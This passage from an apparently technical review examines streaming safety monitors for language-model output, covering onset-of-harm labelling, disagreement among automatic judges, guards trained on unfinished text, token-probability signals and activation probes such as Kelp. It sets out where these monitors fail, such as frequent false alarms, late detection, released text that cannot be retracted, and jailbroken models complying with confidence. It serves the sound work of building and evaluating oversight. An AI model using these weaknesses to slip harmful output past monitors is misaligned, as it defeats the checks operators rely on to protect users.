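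The cinema response has six pieces under this rule because of the comma in the fourth sentence. If the annotated onset is the third piece, the program labels the prefixes ending after pieces 1 and 2 as safe and those ending after pieces 3, 4 and 6 as unsafe. It leaves out the prefix ending after piece 5. If the annotator chooses the first piece instead, the first two prefixes become unsafe, so one disputed judgment changes two of the labels a monitor learns from.

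Yu and colleagues also define an "uncertain" label for prefixes that show signs of risk but provide too little evidence. The promise to help someone avoid paying seems to fit this definition. But the program labels every prefix it takes from before the onset of harm as safe, so the training examples partly contradict the written definition.

*NExT-Guard* studies alarm timing on 300 responses in which people marked the first unsafe token by hand, but only where the unsafe part was easy to locate. None of the three larger datasets has both onset labels and on-policy responses, meaning responses from the model being monitored. FineHarm and StreamSafe can show roughly where harm begins, but only in text from other models. StreamGuardBench has responses from the monitored model, but only one label for each response.

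### How far to trust an automatic judge

Most of these labels come from other AI systems. For the new responses in FineHarm, Li and colleagues took a majority vote of three moderation tools: Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API and LlamaGuard. The Alibaba team mainly used Kimi-K2, a large language model from Moonshot AI, which labelled responses according to a written policy. For one group of prompts, the labels came from the original dataset.

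Rao and colleagues give the most useful figures on how reliable such labels are. They used GPT-4 to check the labels of their training data, then had annotators review 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators on 95% of the labels for whether a response was a refusal and 92% of those for whether a prompt was harmful. It agreed on only 82% of the labels for whether a response was harmful, which matter most for a runtime monitor.

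People find this judgment difficult too. On the test set, the three annotators' agreement about harmful responses had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. This measure is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In a hypothetical case where chance alone would make two annotators agree 60% of the time, a kappa of 0.50 would mean they agreed 80% of the time. Some of GPT-4's disagreements with the majority may therefore be reasonable readings of unclear cases.

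FineHarm seems to have inherited many of these labels. It took 37,902 responses from the WildGuard collection, whose training set has 37,976, so nearly all of them probably came from that set. Rao and colleagues trained their own guard model on the same data, so a test of that guard on FineHarm would largely reuse its training data.

The other audits are harder to interpret. The Alibaba team compared Kimi-K2's verdicts with human ones and revised the policy until the accuracy met a target, but doesn't give the target in its main account of the process. Yu and colleagues inspected a subset of StreamSafe themselves instead of recruiting outside annotators, and didn't report how often they found mistakes. The Qwen team labeled its training data by combining the votes of several Qwen models, and reports an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

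Even an accurate judge can distort the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and the judge labels 95% of the unsafe ones and 95% of the safe ones correctly. It misses 5 unsafe responses and wrongly labels 45 safe ones as unsafe, so it labels 140 responses as unsafe in total. A monitor that is always right would flag only 95 of those 140, giving it a measured detection rate of 68% and an F1 of 0.79.

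If the same judge labels a monitor's training data and grades the monitor, the monitor can improve its score by learning to copy the judge's mistakes. A monitor that copied every mistake would get a perfect score from the judge, but its F1 against the true labels would be 0.79.

Kelp has this advantage on the parts of StreamGuardBench that Kimi-K2 labelled, since it trains on similar labels. Competing guard models such as LlamaGuard3 learned from other data and policies. Kelp may still be the better detector, but part of its lead could come from matching Kimi-K2's labels on borderline cases. Labels from people, or from a judge not used in training, would help show how much of the lead comes from better detection.

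When the Qwen team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give safer answers, Qwen3Guard supplied the training signal. The team therefore used two other judges to grade the result, the WildGuard model and the much larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B is only partly independent of Qwen3Guard, because a version of it had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

The two judges disagreed considerably. Before the training, Qwen3-235B labeled 47.5% of the small model's direct answers safe, and WildGuard 64.7%. After training that also rewarded helpfulness, the figures were 86.5% and 98.1%. The improvement was large by both judges' labels, so that conclusion is fairly secure. But a benchmark built from the answers given after training would have about seven times as many unsafe responses if Qwen3-235B labeled them (13.5%) as it would if WildGuard did (1.9%).

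### Two very different scores on SafeRLHF

Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model that judges complete responses, has an F1 score of 93.2 in Yu and colleagues' paper and 63.2 in *NExT-Guard*. On BeaverTails, another dataset of labelled responses, it scores 84.3 and 84.8 in the two papers, so neither team is likely to have made a general error in running it.

Other guards show the same gap on SafeRLHF. The Qwen team's own tests agree closely with *NExT-Guard*:

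| Guard model | Yu and colleagues | *NExT-Guard* | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 93.2 | 63.2 | 64.2 or 70.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 92.3 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88.7 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 86.3 | 41.5 | 42.5 |

The Qwen team reports two scores for Qwen3Guard because the guard can label a response "controversial". It scores 70.5 when these responses count as unsafe and 64.2 when they count as safe. This choice explains at most about 6 points of the 30-point gap, and it can't explain the gap for guards without a "controversial" category.

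A more likely cause is that the papers used different test data under nearly the same name. Yu and colleagues and *NExT-Guard* both cite *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a dataset with 44,600 prompts and answers from several Alpaca models. But researchers use several datasets with this name. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a version with 10,000 samples, while *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) describes a test set of 8,210 response pairs.

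The Qwen team says it generally followed Rao and colleagues' settings for English datasets. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on a training method called Safe RLHF, but not the 2024 dataset paper. This suggests that the lower scores may come from an earlier version of the data, though it doesn't prove it.

A different share of unsafe responses could produce a gap this large. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a monitor has an F1 of 0.63 if 9.5% of the responses are unsafe and 0.93 if 76% are. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because LlamaGuard3 loses about 45 points and Qwen3Guard only 30. With u for the share of unsafe responses, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, F1 can be rearranged as:

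2 ÷ F1 − 1 = (1 + F × (1 − u) ÷ u) ÷ D

If the two test sets differed only in u, the left-hand side would change in proportion to F ÷ D for each guard. It changes by 2.28 for LlamaGuard3 and 1.02 for Qwen3Guard, so LlamaGuard3's ratio of false alarms to detections would have to be more than twice Qwen3Guard's. But when Yu and colleagues ran both guards on growing prefixes of their Safe-RLHF responses, LlamaGuard3 flagged 15% of the safe responses and Qwen3Guard flagged 20%. These rates include alarms partway through a response, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the unsafe responses or their labels also differ between the test sets.

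The labels could differ because the dataset's creators wrote prompts for several levels of harm, from minor to severe, and teams might disagree on whether a mildly harmful answer is unsafe. Yu and colleagues say only that they used the full test split, and *NExT-Guard* gives neither the size of its SafeRLHF test set nor the share of unsafe responses. These descriptions are not enough to establish the cause of the discrepancy.

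*NExT-Guard*'s monitor has an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.7 for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the guard it builds on. The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where the monitor scores 88.8 and Qwen3Guard scores 63.2. On the other two datasets, the monitor averages 82 and Qwen3Guard averages 85. *NExT-Guard* selects the monitor's features using samples from the training portions of existing safety datasets. If SafeRLHF was among them, the monitor may have adapted to that dataset's labels, which the older guards could not have done.

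## Detecting unsafe output from text and token probabilities

A monitor without access to the protected model's activations can still use the response text and, if the service returns them, the token probabilities. Most such monitors are guard models, which need only the text and can therefore work with any model.

### Guards trained on complete responses

The simplest approach is to rerun an ordinary guard model each time the response grows. But the guard was trained only on complete responses, so its training doesn't determine how it should score a fragment that ends with "you would first need". The guard might pass the fragment because nothing harmful has appeared yet, or flag it because harmful responses often begin that way.

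To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained four classifiers on complete responses from FineHarm. They tested each one on complete test responses and then on the same responses as they grew token by token.

| Classifier (parameters) | Detection rate, complete | Detection rate, growing | False alarm rate, complete | False alarm rate, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion) | 96.0% | 96.5% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
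| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 94.5% | 90.6% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 98.3% | 98.7% | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 92.3% | 98.4% | 6.7% | 36.8% |

The main problem is false alarms, although Li and colleagues had argued that such guards act too late. They occurred even with a cautious alarm rule. For three of the four classifiers, the best rule was the strictest one tried, which required ten tokens with scores of 0.9 or more. A still stricter rule might have worked better, so the problem may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

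Yu and colleagues found that SentGuard caught fewer unsafe responses early when it was trained only on full conversations. They compared that version with one trained on prefixes as well, and both checked the text at every comma and full stop. On WildGuardTest, the human-labelled test set of the WildGuard collection, the version trained only on full conversations flagged 61% of the unsafe responses by the second check, while the version also trained on prefixes flagged 89%.

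Yu and colleagues don't report the first version's false alarm rate, so the second version could be detecting unsafe responses earlier just because it flags all responses more readily. They reject this explanation because the second version was still ahead at later checks, but a monitor that flags too readily would be ahead there too. Stronger evidence against it is that the second version flagged only 4.5% of the safe responses. Its false alarm rate therefore can't be more than 4.5 points above the first version's, which is small compared with the 27-point gain in early detection.

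A guard trained on complete responses can flag fragments too readily or too late. The timing of the checks probably matters too. Li and colleagues checked in the middle of phrases, which gives many more chances for a false alarm than checking at the end of a sentence, where the text looks more like the complete responses in the training data.

### Three guards trained on unfinished text

Three recent designs include unfinished responses in their training. All three receive the user's prompt and the response so far, but they differ in what they learn from and how often they run.

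| | SCM | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
| Training labels | One per token and one per response | One per token and one per prompt | One per prefix |
| Checks on a 160-token response | 160 | 160, plus one on the prompt | About 16 |
| Alarm in the main tests | Four harmful tokens in total | Two harmful tokens in a row | One "unsafe" or "uncertain" verdict |

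The streaming content monitor (SCM) is the guard that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm. It runs on a separate Qwen2.5 model and reads only text, although Yu and colleagues list it among monitors that reuse the protected model's internals.

During training, SCM has two scorers. One gives every token a harm score. The other reads the guard's activations at the last token and scores the response as a whole. The training procedure tries to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors:

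L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_response + β L_consistency

The first two terms penalise wrong token scores and wrong response scores, and α and β set the weights. When Li and colleagues set α to zero, so that the token labels no longer counted, false alarms became frequent. The third term penalises disagreement between the two scorers. If r is the response's harm score and m is the highest score of any token in it, then:

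L_consistency = −log(1 − r + r × m)

If the response scorer gives 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the loss is 1.27, which pushes the guard to find at least one harmful token. If the highest token score were 0.95, the loss would be only 0.05. Li and colleagues also want every token in a benign response to count as benign, but this formula hardly enforces that, because the loss is 0.01 when the response scores 0.1 and one token scores 0.9. The guard has to learn it from the token labels instead.

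The results fit this reading of the formula. Without the consistency term, the largest SCM's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 92.4%, while its false alarm rate improved from 2.3% to 0.7%. In the middle-sized SCM, both rates got worse.

After training, the response scorer is no longer needed. The token scorer monitors the output and stops it after a set number of harmful tokens, which don't have to be consecutive. This suits FineHarm's labels, which mark only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. A rule that required several harmful tokens in a row would restart its count at words like "the" and "of".

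On FineHarm's test set, the largest SCM has a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for benign ones) of 97.5. The 7-billion-parameter classifier in the first table has 78.6 on growing responses, but it also did poorly on complete ones, so a comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is fairer. At that size, SCM has 97.9, while the ordinary classifier has 87.8 on growing responses and 98.2 on complete ones. SCM therefore avoids nearly all of the ordinary classifier's drop in F1 on growing responses. Schirmer and colleagues later ran the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM on FineHarm with their own alarm rules and also detected nearly all the harmful responses.

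SCM needed only the first 18% of a harmful response on average, and it stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10%, which is about 42 words for one of average length in FineHarm. SCM can't be relying on the prompt alone, since a rule that did so would flag 37% of the benign responses. But it could do very well by combining the prompt with the first few words of the response, which often show whether the model is refusing or complying. Much of SCM's early detection may therefore come from recognizing that the model is complying with a harmful request. This is useful, but it would wrongly flag a response that begins helpfully and turns out to be harmless. FineHarm probably has few of these, because its filter removed benign responses containing a sentence that looked harmful.

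### Labels from possible continuations

SCM's token labels are based on grammar, which is a crude way to decide where harm begins. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a more careful method that uses two tests.

The first test measures how often a prefix leads to unsafe or borderline content. Several language models complete each prefix of an unsafe response, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version of the guard that judges complete responses, assesses every result. The prefix fails if at least 85% of the results are unsafe or "controversial", the guard's label for borderline content. The Qwen team chose this threshold because it agreed well with human judgments in pilot experiments.

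This test alone would place the onset too early, because a model that has begun to comply with a harmful request may produce something harmful from almost any opening. The second test therefore has a large model, Qwen3-235B, judge only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token at which both tests find harm. That token and all later ones get the response's original label, and all earlier tokens are labeled safe.

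In the response about getting into a cinema without paying, perhaps nine out of ten continuations of "I'll help you get into the film without paying" would explain how, so the prefix fails the first test. The judge might still pass it because it contains no method. Once the response reaches the sentence about the side door, both tests would probably detect harm. Conversely, if the judge flags an alarming phrase that is usually followed by harmless text, the continuation test can override that judgment.

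Because both tests must agree, the method never marks a token as unsafe before the judge detects harm in the text. The guard therefore learns to recognise harm that has already appeared rather than predict it. The labels also depend on the judgments of the two models that made them. A judge with a stricter policy could place the onset of harm at the first sentence of the cinema response.

Making these labels takes a lot of computation, but all of it happens before deployment. If each prefix had ten continuations, for example, a 200-token response would need 2,000 continuations and as many verdicts. At runtime, Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two small classifiers, called heads, to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One head scores the prompt once, when it is complete, so that the system can refuse before the protected model writes anything. The other scores each token of the response. Both also name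 a category of harm.

The streaming guard processes each token only once. The Qwen team compared its speed with that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which received the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token response, Qwen3Guard-Gen processes 1,760 tokens over ten calls, while the streaming guard processes 320. The gap grows with the length of the response. An operator could narrow it by storing Qwen3Guard-Gen's computations for text it has already processed, though each call would still have to generate a written verdict.

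On seven English test sets of responses, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream averages an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete responses. The 4-billion-parameter streaming version loses slightly less, scoring 81.8 against 83.7. These averages use whichever treatment of "controversial" responses scored better on each test set, but the choice changes the largest streaming guard's score by at most 1.5 points.

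To test the guard's timing, the Qwen team had annotators mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. This is better evidence of good timing than SCM's 18%, because it compares the alarm with a human judgment of where the harm begins. The result probably overstates the guard's accuracy a little, since the team had removed responses on which the annotators disagreed.

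Another experiment combined the guard with CARE, a system that responds to an alarm by deleting the latest text and having the model try again, up to five times. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. The answers also scored higher for quality. These results depend on the guard, the model and the retries together, so they don't show how much a more accurate guard would add.

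### Showing text only after the check

Even an accurate streaming guard may flag harmful text after the user has read it, so SentGuard's buffer hides each new piece of text until the guard has approved it. The protected model writes the next piece in the meantime.

When the guard checks one piece of a response while the model writes the next, the added delay depends on which is faster. If a check takes D milliseconds and the model takes c milliseconds to write the next piece, each check adds max(0, D − c) milliseconds. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 36 milliseconds per check. Their average response has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, so a model that writes 40 tokens per second takes 250 milliseconds per piece. At these speeds, the guard finishes before the model does, and only the final check adds any delay. If the model paused for every check instead, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds.

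At 320 tokens per second, the guard falls slightly behind, and Yu and colleagues report a total delay of 102.5 milliseconds (their formula gives about 107). They calculated these delays from averages, which leaves out some waiting. For example, "Well," is a separate piece, and a model that writes 160 tokens per second finishes its two tokens in about 12 milliseconds, long before a 36-millisecond check is done. Few readers would notice delays this short, but text without punctuation could cause a longer wait. A list of steps with no commas or full stops would stay hidden until the whole list was complete.

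The buffer can't retract a piece that it has already released. In the cinema example, a guard that detects harm only when the instruction is complete would stop the sentence about walking in, but the buffer would already have released the one about the side door. An operator could also put the same buffer in front of SCM or Qwen3Guard-Stream, instead of SentGuard, and keep their token-level scores.

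SentGuard is itself a language model that writes a verdict of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by its reasons. The verdict comes first so that the software can act on it immediately. Training uses full conversations from StreamSafe in the first stage, then a mixture of full conversations and prefixes in the second. In the second stage, the loss on prefixes counts four times as much as the loss on full conversations.

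SentGuard makes fewer checks than token-level guards, which Yu and colleagues present as an advantage, but each of its checks covers more text. For a 160-token response, SentGuard's 16 checks process a total of 1,360 tokens of response text if each check starts again from the beginning of the response, while a token-level guard processes each token once.

In its main result, averaged over five test sets (BeaverTails, Safe-RLHF, XSTest, WildGuardTest and StreamSafe), SentGuard flagged 90.5% of the unsafe responses within two "sentences" and raised a false alarm on 7.4% of the safe ones. Because its sentences also end at commas, two of them come to only about 20 tokens on StreamSafe. That is very early, and perhaps too early in some cases, since a response may not contain anything harmful by then. The 90.5% includes alarms raised before any harmful content appeared.

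The choice of underlying model made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and all four flagged 89.6% to 89.8% of the unsafe responses in StreamSafe within two pieces. This suggests that the training labels matter more than the size of the guard, at least on a test set built the same way as the training data.

### Signals from token probabilities

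All three guards add a second model to the system. Token probabilities cost almost nothing, because the protected model computes them anyway. One signal based on them is entropy, which the 2024 benchmark used to measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A service that returns probabilities for only a few of these tokens allows no more than an estimate. A log-probability signal needs only the token that the model actually wrote. Schirmer and colleagues divide a solution to a mathematics problem into steps and give each step the score of its least probable token:

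s_k = min log p(w_j | prompt, w₁, …, w_{j−1})

The minimum is over all tokens w_j in step k. A low score means that the model assigned a low probability to at least one token in the step. The monitor raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

For example, suppose a model writes "So 7 × 8 = 54" and gives "54" a probability of 0.3 and every other token at least 0.8. The step's score is log 0.3, or −1.20. The low probability is a useful warning, because a model that could reliably multiply 7 by 8 would have put nearly all its probability on "56". But a correct step can score almost as low. If the model is equally likely to begin the step with "So", "Thus" or "Hence", the first word has a probability of about 0.33 and the step scores −1.10, even though any of the three words would be correct.

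Long steps are also more likely to trigger false alarms. If each token of a correct solution had a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others, a 10-token step would trigger an alarm 18% of the time and a 50-token step 64% of the time.

Uncertainty often accompanies factual errors, as in the multiplication example, although a model can also learn a popular misconception and repeat it with confidence. Uncertainty is a much weaker sign of harm. A model that complies with a request for a fraudulent email may assign each word a high probability, because such emails use stock phrases. A harmless poem may contain many improbable words.

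Uncertainty might help at one point, where the model either refuses or complies. Suppose it gives refusal a probability of 0.9 and compliance 0.1. The log-probability at that point is −2.30 if the model complies and −0.11 if it refuses, so a low value would give some warning. Entropy would be the same in both cases because it depends on the probabilities before the model chooses. But if a user has found a prompt that makes the model comply 95% of the time, compliance has a log-probability of −0.05 and refusal looks unusual instead. Log-probability would then fail in the cases where a monitor is most needed.

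### A comparison on mathematics problems

Schirmer and colleagues tested how much accuracy a monitor loses if it relies on token probabilities instead of a separate model. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct attempt problems from MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems, and counted a solution as unsafe if its final answer was wrong. OpenAI's language model o3-mini labeled the solutions by comparing each final answer with the correct one. 26% of the solutions were right.

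The separate model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. Schirmer and colleagues fed its scores and the log-probability scores into the same four monitors and set the thresholds to target the same false alarm rates, from 5% to 50%.

Near a target of 30%, monitors detected over 90% of the wrong solutions when they used the process reward model and about half when they used log-probabilities. For 1,000 solutions, of which 740 are wrong, that is more than 666 detections against about 370. Flagging 30% of all solutions at random would detect 222, so log-probabilities provide information about errors, but far less than the process reward model does.

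The choice of formula doesn't seem to explain the weak result. Schirmer and colleagues found the minimum more informative than other ways of combining a step's log-probabilities. Measures that use the full distribution over next tokens performed about the same in their tests.

The experiment tested one fairly weak model on one kind of task, with no harmful content. For harmful responses, Schirmer and colleagues used guard models as signals and didn't test log-probabilities. Their result therefore doesn't show that log-probabilities would detect half of the harmful responses, or that a guard model would outperform them by a similar margin. Log-probabilities could do worse on harmful content, because a model that complies confidently assigns its response a high probability, or better on a model that seldom complies and assigns its response a low probability when it does. Testing this would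 require harmful and harmless responses from the same model, with both signals compared at the same false alarm rate.

Li and colleagues applied token probabilities to harmful text only in their first attempt at labelling FineHarm. They compared an uncensored model with its safety-trained counterpart and marked a token as harmful if the two models' probabilities for it differed by 0.5 or more. An SCM trained on these labels detected 99.2% of the harmful responses but flagged 17.4% of the benign ones. When trained on the grammar-based labels instead, the same SCM detected 98.0% and flagged 2.1%.

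A monitor could make the same comparison during generation by running an uncensored model alongside the protected one. This would avoid flagging the harmless poem, because both models would probably give its words similarly low probabilities. The monitor could still miss confident compliance, because once a prompt has bypassed the protected model's safety training, both models may give the harmful words a high probability.

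## Detecting unsafe output from the model's internal activations

A guard model has to process every response again, even though the protected model has already computed activations for the same text to choose each next token. Anyone with white-box access can run a small classifier on these activations and avoid most of the computation a second model would need. Published comparisons don't clearly show that this makes a monitor more accurate, because they often change the training data or the alarm rule along with the type of access.

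### From a hidden state to a score

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. This state depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, because each layer can draw on earlier tokens. A monitor that reads only the latest hidden state can therefore pick up much more information than the latest token contains.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

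s_t = σ(w · h_t + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here h_t is the hidden state at token t, w is the list of weights and b is the constant.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the probe had learned weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. For a prefix with hidden state (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the score is 0.88. For a prefix with hidden state (0.2, 1.0), the total is −1.1 and the score is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe divides the plane along a straight line and flags every prefix on one side.

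To train the probe, developers run the model over labelled responses, save the hidden states, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels. The model doesn't change. Each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer has 3,585 parameters, compared with about 7 billion in the model.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe works on new responses, the activations contain enough information to predict the label. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that it "knows" its output is dangerous. Activations also reflect the topic of the prompt, the format of the answer and other features that may correlate with the label. On FineHarm, for instance, a probe could do well just by recognising harmful prompts.

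One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe has found is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They had seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, answer 500 trivia questions, and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. Then they shifted the activations both ways along the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones, at several strengths, but no wrong answer became right in any model.

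This suggests that the probes had found something that accompanies wrong answers without causing them. But a model that never learned a fact can't produce it, however its activations change, so a better test might be whether the shift makes the model answer "I don't know". The experiment also changed the activations at only one point, just before the answer. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of intervention might have worked.

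A monitor can detect unsafe output using a signal that is merely correlated with harm, but the correlation may not hold on new text. For instance, a probe that had learned to recognise numbered steps could miss harmful instructions written as a story.

### Hallucination probes and output confidence

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with a grey-box signal, the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to its own answer. This confidence measure had a higher AUC than the probes in all five models with 410 million parameters or more.

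| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The largest gap here is 0.101, although the paper's abstract gives 0.157. With 500 questions, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so chance could explain the gaps for the three middle-sized models but is less likely to explain those for the two largest.

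The comparison isn't entirely even. Confidence covers the whole answer, while the probe used a single hidden state from just before the answer or from one of its first few tokens. Each probe also had only about 400 training questions, and more might have helped. On the other hand, the table gives the probe's best result over five positions, which favors the probe.

Unlike confidence, the probe can give a score before the model writes anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC at that point was 0.63. This might be enough to trigger a search for sources, but a service that used the score to block answers would block many correct ones.

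None of this shows that confidence would beat a probe at detecting harmful content, which a model can write with high confidence. For factual errors, though, an operator should probably try token probabilities before building a probe.

### How Kelp remembers earlier tokens

Kelp, the probe built by Li and colleagues at Alibaba, detects harmful content. They argue that a model's latest hidden state is a poor indicator of such content because the model learned to use that state to predict the next word. For example, if a response explains how to sneak into a cinema and ends with "Enjoy the film", the hidden state at those last words may mostly reflect a friendly goodbye. Kelp therefore keeps a memory of the response and updates it at every token.

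It starts by compressing the hidden state from one of the model's middle layers into a shorter list of numbers, x_t. It then combines x_t with the old memory, m_{t−1}, to form a candidate for the new memory:

c_t = tanh(W x_t + U (k_t × m_{t−1}))

W and U are learned weights, and tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. The new memory is a mixture of the old one and the candidate:

m_t = (1 − z_t) × m_{t−1} + z_t × c_t

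Kelp computes two gates, k_t and z_t, from x_t and the old memory, with values between 0 and 1. The gate k_t controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate, and z_t controls how much of the candidate goes into the new memory. For example, if a number in the old memory is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.9, the new number is 0.27 when z_t is 0.1 and 0.76 when z_t is 0.8. Kelp can therefore learn to change its memory quickly at a revealing phrase and slowly during filler. A linear classifier turns the memory into a score. Before the response begins, Kelp fills the memory with a summary of the prompt.

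The paper derives this design from a differential equation and adds a step that moves the memory further in the direction it has just moved. During generation, this extra movement is only 1/2048 of the original change, so Kelp's memory is in practice a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard component that predates today's language models.

### Training with one label per response

Kelp's training data has only one label per response, so it doesn't show where in a response the probe's score should rise. The Kelp team assumes that an unsafe response starts safely and then turns harmful. The loss trains the probe to score the first ten tokens of every response as safe and the last ten according to the response's label, so in an unsafe response the score has to rise somewhere in between. The assumption about the opening seems reasonable for this data, since a language model used to find the first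 harmful word placed it among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples.

Two more terms in the loss compare neighbouring scores. One penalises every change, so that the score doesn't jump about. The other, the monotonicity term, is supposed to penalise a falling harm score, because a response that has become unsafe stays unsafe. The paper prints it as:

L_mono = mean of max(0, y_t − y_{t−1})

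If y is the harm score, the sign is wrong. With harm scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the only fall is from 0.8 to 0.2, so the penalty before averaging should be 0.6. The printed formula instead adds the two rises, for a total of 1.4. To match the stated aim, it would have to be max(0, y_{t−1} − y_t).

The formula as printed would be correct if y were the score for "benign", but the paper defines y as a list of scores, one for each class. If the term covered the probabilities of both classes, it would penalise rises and falls equally, because one probability rises by as much as the other falls. The most likely explanation is a notation error, but only the code could confirm this. *PlugGuard*, a later version of the paper that renames the probe, describes the aim of the loss more loosely, as consistency with a policy of stopping once a response is harmful.

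The team also tested the memory and the loss separately, on the responses that Qwen3-8B gave to WildGuard prompts:

| Version | F1 at the last token | Streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the latest hidden state | 0.241 | 0.498 |
| With the memory only | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| With the new loss only | 0.667 | 0.412 |
| Kelp (both) | 0.846 | 0.833 |

With the memory alone, the probe judged complete responses well but did badly when any single token could flag the response as unsafe. It did well during generation only with the loss added. On prompts from S-Eval, another safety dataset, the memory alone gave a streaming F1 of 0.90 and adding the loss raised it only to 0.92, so the benefit of the loss depends a lot on the dataset.

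### What Kelp's lead over other monitors measures

On the same WildGuard prompts, a small text classifier came fairly close to Kelp and far outperformed an earlier probe. Kelp's streaming F1 was 0.833, compared with 0.766 for the classifier, RoBERTa, and 0.331 for the earlier probe, ShieldHead, which reads the model's last layer. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and has 125 million parameters. It had no access to activations and could read at most 512 tokens, while the responses could run to 2,048.

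But ShieldHead's score is not much better than a monitor would get by flagging everything. Of the 1,725 responses, 284 were unsafe, so flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.28. If ShieldHead caught every unsafe response, it must also have flagged about 80% of the safe ones to get its score.

On two datasets with images, ShieldHead and both versions of DSA, another probe in the comparison, almost certainly flagged every response. In the set from MM-SafetyBench, 110 of the 200 responses were unsafe, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.710, and all three scored 0.710. In the set from FigStep, flagging everything gives 0.746, and all three again had exactly that score.

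The alarm rule is probably the cause, because a single high score was enough to flag a response. DSA was not designed for streaming. A higher threshold, or a rule that required several high scores, might have helped these probes considerably. ShieldHead's F1 on WildGuard was 0.585 when only the last token counted. The large gap between Kelp and the older probes therefore partly reflects how well each suited this alarm rule.

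Training data matters too. The paper's appendix gives training settings for RoBERTa, ShieldHead and DSA, so the Kelp team evidently trained them itself, presumably on StreamGuardBench, although it doesn't name the data. The guard models LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma2 ran as released in the main comparison. When the team fine-tuned them on StreamGuardBench, their streaming F1 rose sharply:

| Monitor | WildGuard prompts | Average of four prompt sets |
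|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3, as released | 0.560 | 0.62 |
| LlamaGuard3, fine-tuned | 0.888 | 0.79 |
| ShieldGemma2, as released | 0.635 | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma2, fine-tuned | 0.798 | 0.82 |
| Kelp | 0.833 | 0.84 |

Most of Kelp's lead over the released guards disappears once the guards are trained on the same data as Kelp, and LlamaGuard3 outperforms it on WildGuard prompts. But the guards had one advantage in this comparison, because checking the text only once every ten tokens gave them fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

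RoBERTa is a better comparison if it was trained on the same labels, which seems likely. Kelp's lead of about 7 points over it is substantial. But Kelp also draws on the language ability of an 8-billion-parameter model, so the lead could come from reading activations, from having a much larger model process the text, or from both.

### How NExT-Guard picks its features

A linear probe gives every number in the hidden state a weight, but a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. According to a common hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have numbers for, so each number takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts a hidden state into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from the few that remain:

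f = TopK(W_enc (h − b)), ĥ = W_dec f + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original h and needs no safety labels.

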